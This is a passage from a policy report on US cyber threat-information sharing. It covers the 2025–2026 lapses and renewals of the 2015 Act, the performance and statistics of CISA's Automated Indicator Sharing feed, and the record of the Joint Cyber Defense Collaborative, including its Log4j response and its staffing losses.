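
Some of the other protections had partial substitutes. Companies still had the agencies' 2014 antitrust statement and the older scheme for critical infrastructure information, and they could argue that FOIA's exemption for confidential business information applied. The clause that preserves legal privilege had no general substitute, so lawyers had good reason not to send CISA the findings of internal investigations.

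Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, told companies to determine immediately whether their sharing relationships could continue. After the second revival, the firm's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) still recommended looking for other legal grounds for sharing in case the Act lapsed again.

### Whether the renewals reach back

The November 2025 renewal probably protects companies retroactively for information they shared during the gap. The law provides that the time it covers "shall be considered to have begun on October 1, 2025," the first day of the gap. Another section, about a charge on certain convicted offenders, states that it does not apply retroactively despite that rule. Congress would have had little need for that exception unless the rule made other sections retroactive.

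The February law also supports this conclusion, because it amended the Act itself. The amended text described a single period from 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2026, with no gap for a plaintiff to cite. The law firm Wiley, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), reads this as a renewal retroactive to the original expiry.

Some doubt remains because courts generally presume that a statute doesn't govern past conduct unless Congress clearly says so, and a plaintiff could argue that changing an end date is not clear enough. Peters's second bill would have removed this doubt for the first gap by addressing the point directly.

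Even when retroactive cover is certain, it does little to persuade a cautious company to share information, because it arrives after the company has decided. A lawyer asked on 15 October 2025 whether to approve a disclosure to CISA could not know when Congress would revive the Act, or on what terms. Retroactive cover is useful to a company that has already shared and then gets sued, but some harms are hard to reverse. If an agency releases a company's submission to a journalist during a gap, a later law can't make it secret again.

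### Whether sharing slowed

The lapses are a rough test of whether liability protection matters. If companies share information mainly because the Act protects them, they should have shared less during the lapses.

Health-ISAC, the sharing center for the health sector, and the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, have said that sharing slowed and lawyers became more involved. But Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more.

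Daniel's account deserves somewhat more weight because he reported little harm, even though all three want Congress to renew the Act and so have a reason to emphasize the damage. But the companies in his group routinely exchange threat intelligence, and much of it is technical data of a kind that was already lawful to share before 2015. Hospitals, by contrast, hold patient records that their lawyers worry about, so both accounts could easily be right about their own members.

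A company that already shares has signed its agreements and connected its systems, so it keeps sharing unless it decides to stop. A company that has never shared needs its lawyers to approve a new arrangement that relies on a law that may expire within weeks. The lapses may therefore do most of their harm by keeping companies from starting to share, which is difficult to measure.

The test has other weaknesses. Both lapses were short, and many companies must have expected Congress to revive the Act. Both also coincided with government shutdowns, so a company may have sent the government less in October 2025 because fewer officials were there to answer. Government output has also fallen for reasons unrelated to the lapses. Daniel sees fewer alerts from CISA, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology now adds context to only some of the software vulnerabilities it catalogs. He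 blames lower staffing and budgets for both.

The lapses are evidence against the most alarming predictions. The Congressional Research Service warned in May 2026 that without the Act's explicit authorizations, the market for security services to other companies "may collapse." There had been no sign of a collapse during the six-week gap. Security vendors had customers before 2015, and those customers can consent to monitoring by contract. A permanent expiry would be a harder test, since contracts would come up for renewal and lawyers could no longer assume that Congress would restore the authorizations.

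Wiley credits the Act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state campaign against US telecommunications networks. It cites a speech in which Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, praised phone companies for inviting FBI technical teams in to help. The cooperation was clearly valuable, but it is weak evidence that the Act's liability protection in particular helped. That protection covers conversations with the FBI only in limited circumstances, and a company can invite investigators into its own network without the Act. The Act was also not in force when Leatherman gave the speech on 16 October 2025.

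### The loss of a protected place to meet

The Act protects the exchange of indicators and defensive measures, but gives less protection to meetings where executives from several companies advise officials on, for example, how the electricity industry should prepare for an attack. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires groups that give federal agencies collective advice to announce their meetings and open them to the public, and few companies would discuss their weaknesses at a public meeting.

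DHS solved this problem in 2006 by setting up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council under a power to exempt advisory bodies from the 1972 law. Industry councils used it to meet officials in private until DHS ended it in March 2025. Officials could still meet companies one at a time, and a briefing at which officials only present information does not ordinarily create an advisory committee. Joint planning was harder because it usually involves several companies agreeing on what the government should do.

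When the 2015 Act lapsed in October 2025, companies lost the antitrust exemption for threat data they might exchange in joint meetings. They had already lost the council, which provided the usual legal setting for those meetings, seven months earlier. Some of the caution that companies showed in late 2025 may have come from that earlier loss, which makes the effects of the lapse harder to isolate.

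A successor, ANCHOR-CI, followed in 2026 and can again give companies and officials a setting for joint work. It can't replace the Act, because a department can decide how its advisory bodies meet but only Congress can tell courts to dismiss a lawsuit. If the Act lapses after 11 December, companies could still meet through ANCHOR-CI, but their lawyers would have to consider more carefully what they share there.

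## Automated Indicator Sharing

The 2015 Act requires DHS to run a system that lets companies send threat information to the government. CISA meets this requirement with Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free feed that has passed unclassified indicators and defensive measures between computers since 2016. Its volume fell from 12 million entries in 2020 to under a million in 2022, then rose to 10 million in 2024. Most of these changes came from one participant leaving and another joining.

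### From sender to recipient

The bank in the first example has to join AIS before it can share the address of its attackers' server there. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)* lists the steps: the bank accepts the terms of use, gets compatible software, obtains a digital certificate that proves its identity, signs an interconnection agreement and tells CISA which internet address it will connect from. The service is free, but the certificate may not be, and a small hospital may have nobody who can do the engineering.

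The bank's software writes the server's address as an entry in Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a standard format for threat data. The entry must contain a pattern to look for, such as any connection to that address, and the time from which the pattern is valid. The bank can add an expiry time, a confidence score, and links to descriptions of the malware or the attackers' methods. It also attaches a Traffic Light Protocol label, whose color indicates how widely recipients may share the information.

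The software then sends the entry to CISA using Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII), a protocol for moving STIX data. CISA's *How to share Cyber Threat Information through AIS* explains that participants connect to a central server that CISA runs, not to each other. According to CISA (2023), the agency receives entries, removes personal information that isn't directly related to a threat, and sends out the rest. A program screens each entry first. If it finds possible personal information, a CISA employee reviews the entry. Since the second version of AIS, the bank has been able to check whether its entry is waiting for review. CISA also removes the bank's name unless the bank agrees to be identified.

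CISA then adds an opinion value to show recipients whether CISA could corroborate the entry from other sources. This differs from the confidence score, which, according to CISA, the entry's publisher uses to state how sure it is that the information is correct.

The entry goes out through one or more of three collections, described in the DHS inspector general's review *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). Every participant can use the public collection, but only agencies that have signed a sharing agreement can use the federal one. A small third collection serves companies and other non-federal bodies in the Cyber Information-Sharing and Collaboration Program (CISCP), an older CISA program with its own agreement.

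The utility's software picks up the entry and applies the rule its staff have set. It might block addresses that CISA has corroborated and only alert an analyst about the others. Blocking every address is risky because attackers often use hijacked servers that also host legitimate websites. A CISA-funded pilot to help state and local governments write such rules produced IACD's *Shareable Workflows for Scoring and Responding to Indicators of Compromise*.

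Many organizations receive AIS data without connecting to AIS directly. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, runs an ISAC for state and local governments. According to CIS's *Standard Feed Formats*, members can load a collection made up only of AIS indicators directly into their security devices. Some commercial products also include AIS data. The number of direct participants therefore understates how many organizations receive the feed, and nobody appears to have published the full number.

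### What the counts show

DHS OIG published these figures for entries shared and for direct participants:

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,732,389 | 33 | 155 |
| 2018 | 4,407,831 | 33 | 219 |
| 2019 | 4,584,463 | 45 | 223 |
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 18 | 117 |
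| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 18 | 87 |

Sharing fell 93% from 2020 to 2022, mostly in 2022, when a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million entries stopped taking part. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from a cybersecurity company that joined that March and passes on data from its customers. The company supplied 89% of the entries in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one.

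Participation fell 65% from its 2020 peak, from 304 organizations to 105. The number of participants has had little to do with the volume of information shared. In 2021 the number of participants halved while sharing fell by only 18%, and in 2024 entries rose nearly tenfold with a net gain of 17 participants.

CISA's yearly totals seem to count an entry twice if it appears in both the public and the federal collection, which affects any estimate of 2024 without the company. The audit's appendix gives a figure for each collection, and these add up exactly to the totals above. The company's entries make up 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one, about 4.4 million in each case, so they are probably the same entries.

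| Collection | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 without the company (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 513,915 | 4,955,678 | 545,000 |
| Federal | 524,899 | 5,319,753 | 904,000 |
| CISCP | 13,782 | 6,151 | 6,000 |
| Total | 1,052,596 | 10,281,582 | 1.46 million |

Without the company, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.46 million, about 38% more than in 2023. (Rounding in the two percentages could move the estimate by about 50,000 either way.) Nearly all of that growth was in the federal collection. The public collection, which most companies use, would have grown by only about 6%.

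The number of distinct entries is lower still. If everything in the public collection was also in the federal one, AIS carried about 5.3 million distinct entries in 2024, or 0.9 million without the company.

The same subtraction makes the earlier collapse look less dramatic. If the departing agency supplied its 9 million entries in 2021, everyone else supplied about 0.9 million that year, close to the 0.8 million shared in 2022. The other participants have probably contributed around a million entries a year throughout, with some growth since 2022, rather than abandoning the feed in 2022 and rushing back in 2024.

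DHS OIG warned that CISA relies too heavily on a few partners, and the loss of the federal agency shows why this is a risk. The company is a somewhat better partner than the raw percentages suggest because its data comes from many customers' networks, but CISA would lose all of that data if the company left.

The auditors blamed the loss of participants on poor outreach. teiss' *CISA Commits to Revitalising Threat Sharing System Following Watchdog Report* says they had made the same criticism in a 2024 audit, where they also faulted CISA for unclear accounting of its spending on AIS. A change of data format may also have contributed. CISA shut down the first version of AIS in May 2023, and the new version used a different format. The number of participants fell from 135 to 88 that year. CISA officials told the auditors that many vendors' products still didn't fully support the latest standards,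 so some organizations may have left because staying meant replacing their software. The auditors did not test this explanation.

### Missing context and late warnings

The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's joint report concluded that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024, but also recorded complaints from the agencies that receive the data. The Commerce Department found that many AIS entries lacked context or enough information to tell whether they were still relevant. It used outside software to fill in what was missing.

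Commerce's problem comes partly from the format. If the bank shares the address of its attackers' server without an expiry time, a recipient can't tell from the entry when to stop blocking it. The criminals may give up the server within a week, and the hosting company may then rent it to a florist. A recipient who still blocks the address gets no protection and can't open the florist's website.

The most serious complaint about timing came from the Treasury's security operations center, which said that CISA's information arrived several weeks or months after the attackers had become active. By then the attackers may have moved to other servers. The information can still help the Treasury search old logs for an intrusion it missed, but it is much less useful for preventing one.

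This is limited evidence against AIS because the Treasury center had chosen not to connect to it and received CISA's indicators through AlienVault, a service that combines many sources. The joint report doesn't say whether the delay arose at AlienVault, at CISA, or with whoever first saw the attack. A second Treasury office, which works with banks, said the information it received from other agencies was timely.

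Defense Department components sometimes waited weeks for another agency to supply enough detail to act on, and a firewall delayed sharing after an AIS update. The Defense Intelligence Agency also reported that it couldn't act on information it received in May 2023 because the information was wrong.

DHS OIG's own test of timeliness was more favorable but very small. The auditors examined 17 unclassified entries from each year and judged all of them timely and adequate. Even if they chose the entries at random, finding no late ones among 17 is compatible with about one entry in six being late. It is also unclear how they chose the entries, because they describe the samples as random in the appendix but say in the description of methods that they used their judgment.

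A questionnaire about AIS also went to 135 participants. Ten replied, all private organizations, and none of the 25 federal participants did. Those interviewed called AIS useful and effective, but organizations that like a service may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it, so their views are weak evidence of what the other 125 think.

The number of entries that agencies received is better evidence. CISA officials said that every entry was available to all participating federal agencies. Yet the Energy Department's count of entries received rose by only about half, from 180,790 in 2023 to 274,972 in 2024, while DHS's total rose nearly tenfold. The Justice Department's count fell by a third, from 184,310 to 123,172. The inspectors general did not explain the gap, but the departments may have filtered the feed or counted entries differently.

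CISA officials reported that recipients have more trouble finding the indicators relevant to their industry than handling the volume. AIS has no collections for individual industries. Some security devices can hold only a limited number of indicators, so a water company that loads millions of uncategorized addresses may have no room for those that matter to it. In May 2024, the Treasury started its own feed, which gathers data from several sources and tailors it to financial institutions.

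Some agencies use the feed as its designers intended. The Energy Department's software downloads new entries automatically and distributes them across the department, and the Justice Department has built many detection rules from AIS data. So the feed has some value, but the published evidence doesn't show how much.

### Why volume is a poor measure

DHS deliberately chose volume and speed over validation for AIS. OODA Loop's *Advancing cybersecurity through automated indicator sharing* (2016) quotes an explanation from the feed's first year, which held that a sharing program can have only two of the three, and that customers wanted a lot of information early and would check it themselves anyway. That was reasonable for a large bank with a team of analysts, but less so for a small utility, which needs a free feed more and is less able to check it.

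Counting entries can mislead because the most numerous kinds, addresses and file hashes, are also the easiest for attackers to replace. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked what defenders can detect by how hard it is for attackers to replace. His "pyramid of pain" has file hashes at the bottom, addresses just above them, and attackers' methods at the top.

A rise in the number of entries in a feed can mean that attackers are evading it more successfully. Suppose one group attacks from a thousand servers in turn and uses the same trick to steal a password every time. A feed can carry a thousand entries for the servers and one for the trick, although the trick may be the only part that still helps a defender next month. If the group responds to blocking by changing servers twice as often, the number of server entries doubles.

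STIX can describe attackers' methods as well as addresses, so AIS could carry more information about methods, which stays useful longer. But writing those descriptions takes staff time, and CISA officials reported that some agencies were unwilling to spend it preparing information for outsiders.

Research on other threat feeds has found a further problem, which is that they share few indicators. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and found that most had little in common. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) found almost no overlap between two leading commercial services. Even for 22 attack groups that both services tracked, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4%. When both listed the same indicator, one service had it about a month later than the other on average.

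If threat feeds rarely duplicate each other, AIS, which is free, probably gives its recipients indicators that their paid feeds lack. But low overlap also suggests that each feed covers only a small part of what attackers are doing, so a feed with ten million entries could still miss most attacks.

Low overlap also makes CISA's opinion value harder to use. The value depends on whether CISA can corroborate an entry, and if most sources see different indicators, CISA will often be unable to corroborate a correct entry. The address the bank noticed is most useful on the first night, when the bank may be the only organization that has noticed it. A utility that blocks only corroborated addresses will avoid many false alarms, but it will also tend to act late on the newest threats.

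Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid services. These users seemed to care less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time, which fits what AIS recipients told CISA about sorting indicators. Such users could easily get more value from a hundred well-described indicators a week than from a hundred thousand without context.

### Measuring the breaches prevented

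There is no count of the breaches that AIS has prevented, although one would settle the argument over its value. CISA officials told the auditors that the system isn't designed to record whether recipients use an indicator or find it useful.

Even a complete record of use would not establish whether AIS prevented a breach, because an investigator would also need to know what would have happened without it. If the utility's firewall blocks a connection to a server used by the bank's attackers, it may have stopped an intrusion. But an employee may have been visiting a harmless website on the same server, or the utility's paid service may already have listed the address. The attackers may also have returned an hour later from a different server.

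CISA could in principle answer this with an experiment that delays a random sample of entries for half the participants and compares how many intrusions each half suffers. But CISA would be withholding real warnings from organizations that had asked for them, and with about a hundred direct participants, serious breaches would probably be too rare to show a difference.

Simpler measures would still be much better than counting entries. CISA could record the time between an attacker's first known use of a server and the warning about it, which would test the Treasury's complaint. It could check what share of AIS entries were already on commercial feeds. It could also ask participants to report when they find a shared indicator in their own networks, since STIX has a standard entry type for such sightings. None of these measures would prove that AIS prevents breaches, but a feed that did badly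 on all three would be unlikely to prevent many.

Without such evidence, it is hard to judge whether AIS is worth its cost, which averages $1 million a month. If the cost was the same in both years, CISA spent about $11 per entry in 2023 and a little over $1 in 2024, but nearly all of that drop came from one company connecting its system. Preventing a handful of serious breaches might justify spending about $12 million a year, but nobody can show that AIS has prevented that many.

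### What CISA has decided

By the end of 2023, CISA had accepted that the feed had to change. *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity*, by CISA associate director Duffy, said that security teams now valued context and precision over volume and speed alone. It announced Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services (TIES), a platform meant to combine CISA's threat feeds with one another and with commercial feeds. AIS would remain available during a two-year transition.

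Progress since then has been slow. In early 2024, CISA asked companies to propose a prototype, which federal civilian agencies would use first, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Requests Proposals for TIES Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Prototype Project*. HigherGov's *Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services (TIES) Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence (CTI) Platform* (2025) lists a forecast contract worth $50 million to $100 million, with an estimated award date of 15 April 2026 and work until April 2029. CISA does not appear to have announced an award.

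In September 2025, days before the Act's original term ended, DHS OIG found that CISA had no approved plan for AIS after that date. It recommended that CISA weigh the feed's costs and benefits and decide whether to keep it. CISA agreed to do the evaluation and estimated that it would finish by 30 June 2026. It said it had no near-term plan to discontinue AIS, even if the Act expired, and promised to present the findings to its leaders only if Congress did not renew the Act. Congress has since kept renewing the Act for a few months at a time, so CISA may never have reached the point at which it promised to decide.

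CISA has decided to keep AIS running for now and eventually connect it to TIES, but has not publicly committed to keeping it long term. If the Act lapses after 11 December, CISA expects companies to share less, and officials have said they would then consider whether AIS was still worth taking money from other priorities. Closing AIS could leave the government without an automated way to exchange indicators with companies, because CISA shut down its classified services in 2023.

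Two developments in 2026 make the feed's future less certain. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October CISA published a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities. The administration's fiscal year 2027 budget proposal, which needs Congress's approval, would cut 55% from the system that integrates threat data across CISA and close the division responsible for much of the agency's outreach, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If it passes, CISA will have fewer people to recruit for the feed, which has lost two-thirds of its participants since 2020.

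## The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

Automated Indicator Sharing can give a utility an address to block, but the utility's analysts need to talk to others tracking the same attack to learn what the intruders did next or whether anyone else has seen them. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a unit that CISA set up in August 2021, is meant to make those conversations routine. Analysts from companies and agencies use it for operational collaboration, which means working together on live threats and planning for future attacks.

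### The planning office that Congress created

JCDC began as a March 2020 recommendation by the Cyberspace Solarium Commission that CISA house a joint planning body. Congress had asked the commission, a group of legislators, officials and outside experts, to devise a national cyber strategy. In a CSIS interview hosted by a former commissioner, *CISA Strategic Plan for 2023-2025*, Jen Easterly, CISA's director from 2021 to January 2025, credited the host's work with giving the agency JCDC.

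Congress adopted the idea in the defense act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021. The U.S. Code's *Joint cyber planning office* establishes an office inside CISA to write plans for defending against cyberattacks and recovering from them. It must include representatives of DHS, the NSA, the FBI, the military's Cyber Command, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The office must develop its plans with companies as far as practicable, especially where companies are better placed than the government to stop an attack.

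The plans must also account for retaliation. If Cyber Command disrupts a foreign hacking group, the group's sponsors may hit back at an American bank or pipeline whose owners knew nothing about the operation. Companies can't prepare for this on their own, which is one of the better arguments for planning jointly with the military and intelligence agencies.

CISA created JCDC by adding members and shared channels, which the statute that created the planning office doesn't mention. The office has no expiry date, so JCDC can continue if the 2015 Act lapses on 11 December. But the office's statute doesn't protect companies from lawsuits. CISA tells participants they are eligible for the 2015 Act's protections if they meet that Act's requirements.

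In its description of JCDC, CISA doesn't explain whether a message in a shared chat channel counts as using the DHS process, which the bar on lawsuits generally requires. As with the FBI, a cautious company can email the indicator to CISA first, though this wouldn't help during a lapse.

### Who joins and on what terms

JCDC started with nine companies, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, the telecommunications companies AT&T, Lumen and Verizon, and the security vendors CrowdStrike, FireEye Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks. All have very large numbers of customers. In The Hill's *CISA announces members of team providing advice on cybersecurity threats*, Easterly said that such companies "by their business model have visibility" and could supply anonymized information about trends. Ransomware was an early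 focus.

JCDC had 321 partner organizations on 6 May 2024, with direct representation from 12 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024). It also works with more than 100 cyber defense organizations abroad. Other federal agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, join particular efforts.

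Membership is voluntary, and companies ask to join by email. CISA welcomes any critical infrastructure organization, as well as anyone with both cybersecurity expertise and a useful view of threats. It expects members to share information as well as receive it. Their representatives should work in operational jobs, such as analyzing threats or responding to incidents, and policy discussions are supposed to happen elsewhere. Some organizations get only a limited partnership.

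A company that joins JCDC can keep its other relationships with the government. For example, a defense contractor can keep working with the NSA's collaboration center, and an energy company with the Energy Department's threat analysis center. CISA presents JCDC as the place to coordinate these separate efforts.

### From one company's finding to a public advisory

Suppose a cloud provider notices that someone is signing in to several customers' accounts with valid passwords. Each connection comes from a home router in the customer's own city, so it looks like an employee working from home. The provider suspects one group is responsible but can't see who controls the routers.

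The provider describes what it has found and attaches a Traffic Light Protocol label. Red restricts the information to the individuals who receive it. Amber lets them share it within their organizations and with clients who need it to protect themselves, while a stricter form of amber allows sharing only within the organization. Green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear allows publication. The provider chooses amber and agrees with CISA's staff on who should see the report.

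CISA then brings together the organizations most likely to know more, often in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. It has permanent channels for particular sectors, creates others for a single problem, and can set up smaller ones for sensitive work. Most efforts involve 20 or fewer organizations.

The analysts compare findings in the channel. A phone company might recognize the routers and find that they all connect to the same two servers. A security vendor might have seen those servers in an intrusion at a port. An intelligence agency might name the group if it can do so without revealing classified information. The provider would then know it is dealing with one campaign, and the port would learn that its intruders have other targets.

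The participants then decide what to tell everyone else. CISA and the other agencies might draft an advisory while the companies check that its advice works on their products and won't lock out real employees. Whoever provided information and labeled it amber must approve its release. CISA publishes the advisory, emails it to subscribers and sends it to ISACs, which pass it on to their members. CISA credits the companies that helped only if they agree.

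AIS might have shared the same finding as a few hundred router addresses. The advisory can describe how the attackers disguise their sign-ins, but skilled people need days or weeks to produce it, so JCDC can handle far fewer threats than a feed can.

The main published figure for JCDC's output doesn't show how often this process works. CISA's *JCDC Success Stories* reports that CISA shared 254 products with JCDC participants and foreign partners in 2023. That total counts CISA's products generally, whether or not they began with a member's finding. One was advice to manufacturers on designing safer software, which drew on comments from hundreds of participants and may well have been worthwhile, but wasn't a response to a live threat.

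### Planning ahead of attacks

JCDC's original purpose was planning, which is separate from the daily exchange of findings. It sets its planning priorities once a year. For 2024 it picked three broad areas: state-sponsored and other advanced attackers, basic security at poorly defended organizations, and emerging technology, including risks from AI.

CISA's *JCDC Resources* lists a plan for remote monitoring and management software, which IT contractors use to control their customers' computers remotely. An attacker who takes over one contractor's software may be able to reach all of that contractor's customers at once. No single company can fix this, because the software makers, the contractors and the customers each control only part of the problem. JCDC has also worked on pipelines, open source software in industrial equipment, and an incident response guide for water utilities.

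Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, said that the unit learned its planning methods from the Defense Department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, according to The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*. Unlike a military commander, JCDC can't order anyone to carry out a plan. Depending on the plan, CISA, another agency or a company may have to act, and the companies are volunteers. Planning is therefore useful mostly for settling things before a crisis, such as whom to call, who can block an attack and what each company is willing to do.

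It is hard to tell whether the plans work until someone needs them. Exercises are the closest substitute for real use, and in 2024 the advisory committee recommended holding one at least every six months to test how JCDC finds the right partners for a problem.

### The Log4j flaw of December 2021

JCDC faced its first major test in late 2021, four months after its launch, when an engineer found a flaw in Log4j, a free software component that records what a program is doing. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of products. An attacker who could get a specially written line of text into those records could take control of the computer. On many systems, typing the text into a login box was enough.

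The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reconstructed what happened:

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, privately reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit whose volunteers maintain Log4j |
| 29 November | The volunteers begin reviewing a fix on a public website |
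| 1 December | The earliest known use of the flaw begins, probably someone testing the engineer's demonstration |
| 6 December | Apache posts a test version of the fix but no warning |
| 9 December | A Chinese security company posts a partly hidden demonstration on WeChat, and reports of attacks appear on Twitter |
| 10 December | Apache releases the fix early, and CISA urges everyone to install it |
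| 13 December | Easterly holds a call with industry leaders and describes the flaw as one of the most serious of her career |
| 14 December | Cloudflare, an internet security company, sees 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw, and Apache discloses two more flaws |
| 17 December | CISA orders federal civilian agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks |

For 15 days, Alibaba's engineer and Apache's volunteers knew about the flaw, and anyone who read the volunteers' public discussion closely could have known too. Nothing in the board's account suggests that JCDC knew before 9 December. Many of the people the board interviewed first heard about the flaw on social media, especially Twitter. The case shows that an alliance of large companies and intelligence agencies can miss a flaw that volunteers are discussing in public. This isn't much of a criticism of JCDC, because researchers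 normally report a flaw privately to whoever can fix it.

JCDC became useful once the attacks had started. Its members gave CISA 17 threat analyses days before publishing them, along with some material they never published, and CISA used both to improve its guidance. CISA also opened Slack channels, which one member told the board helped information flow in both directions. A few days' head start mattered because one technology company saw scanning for vulnerable computers surge less than two hours after the flaw became public.

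However, much of the response happened without JCDC. Apache wrote the fix, and Cisco's threat research team published its own advisory on 10 December, the same day as CISA's first statement. Security researchers used Twitter to swap indicators and describe how attackers were evading the first defenses. The slowest job was finding every copy of Log4j, because nobody had a list of the products that contained it. Each organization had to search its own systems, and one federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks.

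JCDC probably made CISA's advice faster and better, but it is impossible to say how many intrusions that prevented. Attackers exploited Log4j less than many experts had expected, and the board knew of no significant Log4j-based attack on critical infrastructure. The board also found no authoritative source on how often attackers had succeeded. The praise for JCDC came largely from CISA and participants, and Easterly had commissioned the review.

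Even so, this is the most detailed public account of JCDC in a crisis, and there may not be another like it. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral and former executive director of the Solarium Commission, testified to Congress that the administration disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025, while the board was investigating the Salt Typhoon attacks on phone companies.

### Members' complaints and CISA's replies

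The Record notes that in February 2024 several unnamed participants told Politico that JCDC was "hampered by mismanagement," slow to act on their tips and short of technical experts. Other reports that year suggested that some companies had withdrawn. OODA Loop's *Under Fire, CISA's JCDC Continues Astride with 2024 Priorities* reports that federal IT experts considered JCDC promising but still in an "infantile state."

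The advisory committee reviewed JCDC that June and was much more favorable. Everyone who briefed it seemed to value JCDC, and they singled out the fast, two-way exchange of intelligence around Russia's war in Ukraine. The reviewers were hardly neutral, since two of them, Chris Inglis and Jim Langevin, had served on the Solarium Commission and most of the others came from companies. But their recommendations match several of the anonymous complaints, so it is unlikely that the complaints came only from a few disgruntled members.

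One complaint was that JCDC had grown too large, from nine companies to 321 organizations in under three years. People share less freely in front of hundreds of strangers. CISA responds that the actual work happens in small groups. Small groups address the trust problem, but they leave most members with little to do. With 20 places in each group, JCDC would need at least 17 groups running at once to give every member a place. Members outside these groups mainly receive emails and postings, which CISA itself describes as one-directional.

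The criteria for membership were also unclear. The committee asked CISA to explain within 60 days what an organization must do to join, to stay in and to take part in each kind of sharing. Easterly (2024), in *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024*, agreed in October but promised only to finish within another 60 days. After three years, JCDC was still studying how to choose and group its members and still filling in a database of what each one could do, which the committee had called a "smart Rolodex." CISA should have known by then which members to call about a given problem.

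Officials partly accepted the criticism that information flowed slowly and in one direction. Romans said that it had been difficult to draw on the rest of CISA and other agencies, and that new channels took time to build. Easterly admitted that the government hadn't always been responsive or transparent. By October 2024, JCDC had new channels for urgent incidents and a monthly dashboard where members could see what it was working on. The dashboard isn't evidence that CISA acts on members' tips any sooner. A better measure of responsiveness would be how long members wait for a useful reply, which CISA doesn't appear to publish.

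Members also thought JCDC spent too much time on policy. The committee agreed that JCDC should spend its time on live and potential incidents, and Easterly accepted this. In November 2024, Jeff Greene, who ran CISA's cybersecurity division, was still asking companies for "brutal honesty" about what needed to improve, according to ID Tech Wire's *CISA wants brutal honesty and feedback on public-private cybersecurity partnerships*.

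The last complaint is that JCDC favors large vendors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Building Regional Cyber Coalitions* proposes admitting more private-sector practitioners who serve local governments and infrastructure operators, because the private sector often doesn't understand how those organizations work. CISA has a good reason to start with the big vendors, since one cloud provider can protect thousands of small organizations that will never join. CISA also points out that membership has no effect on federal contracts and isn't an endorsement.

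Even under those rules, a security vendor in a small working group learns about a threat before its competitors do, and an amber label generally lets it use that information to protect its paying customers. This helps the customers and gives the vendor a reason to contribute. But it also means the choice of whom to invite has commercial consequences, so CISA needs criteria it can defend.

### The loss of contractors and staff

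JCDC's problems in 2024 were those of a young organization with many members and too few technical staff. In 2025 it lost most of its support staff. DHS failed to renew a contract with the technology firm ICF before it expired on 25 July, and the number of ICF contractors at JCDC fell from more than 100 to 10, according to people who spoke anonymously to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA could keep those ten only through two-week extensions, and only until the end of September.

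The contractors arranged meetings, wrote memos and helped manage relations with other federal agencies. This coordination is how a tip from one company leads to a meeting of the right 15 organizations. Without it, the Slack channels can stay open while nobody follows up on members' posts. JCDC had few federal employees, and only a handful of them handled its partnerships with more than 100 agencies. At the time, JCDC was also leading CISA's effort to understand Chinese state attacks on US infrastructure.

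The lapse seems to have been an administrative failure rather than a decision to shrink JCDC. Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, required her office's approval for nearly every contract in the department. One source had heard that a one-year extension for ICF was waiting along with more than a thousand similar requests. CISA replied that it was reviewing its contracts to eliminate waste and taking steps to avoid any effect on operations, but it declined to name those steps. It is not publicly clear whether DHS later approved the extension or hired replacements.

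CISA as a whole was shrinking too. *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025) quotes an employee as saying that the agency had lost about 1,000 people and was down to around 2,200. Those figures don't include contractors. Many of those who left were senior or mid-level career officials, who would have been hard to replace quickly. JCDC relied on experts elsewhere in CISA, and Romans had trouble getting their time even before the cuts.

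The shortage continued into 2026. In April, Montgomery told a House subcommittee that CISA had assessed its vacancies at 40% in key mission areas. Press reports in 2025 suggested that the agency's Stakeholder Engagement Division had lost as much as 95% of its staff. That division is separate from JCDC, but it handled many of CISA's other relationships with companies, and JCDC had been planning to combine its membership records with the agency's wider system for tracking them. The administration's 2027 budget would cut CISA's funding by another $707 million.

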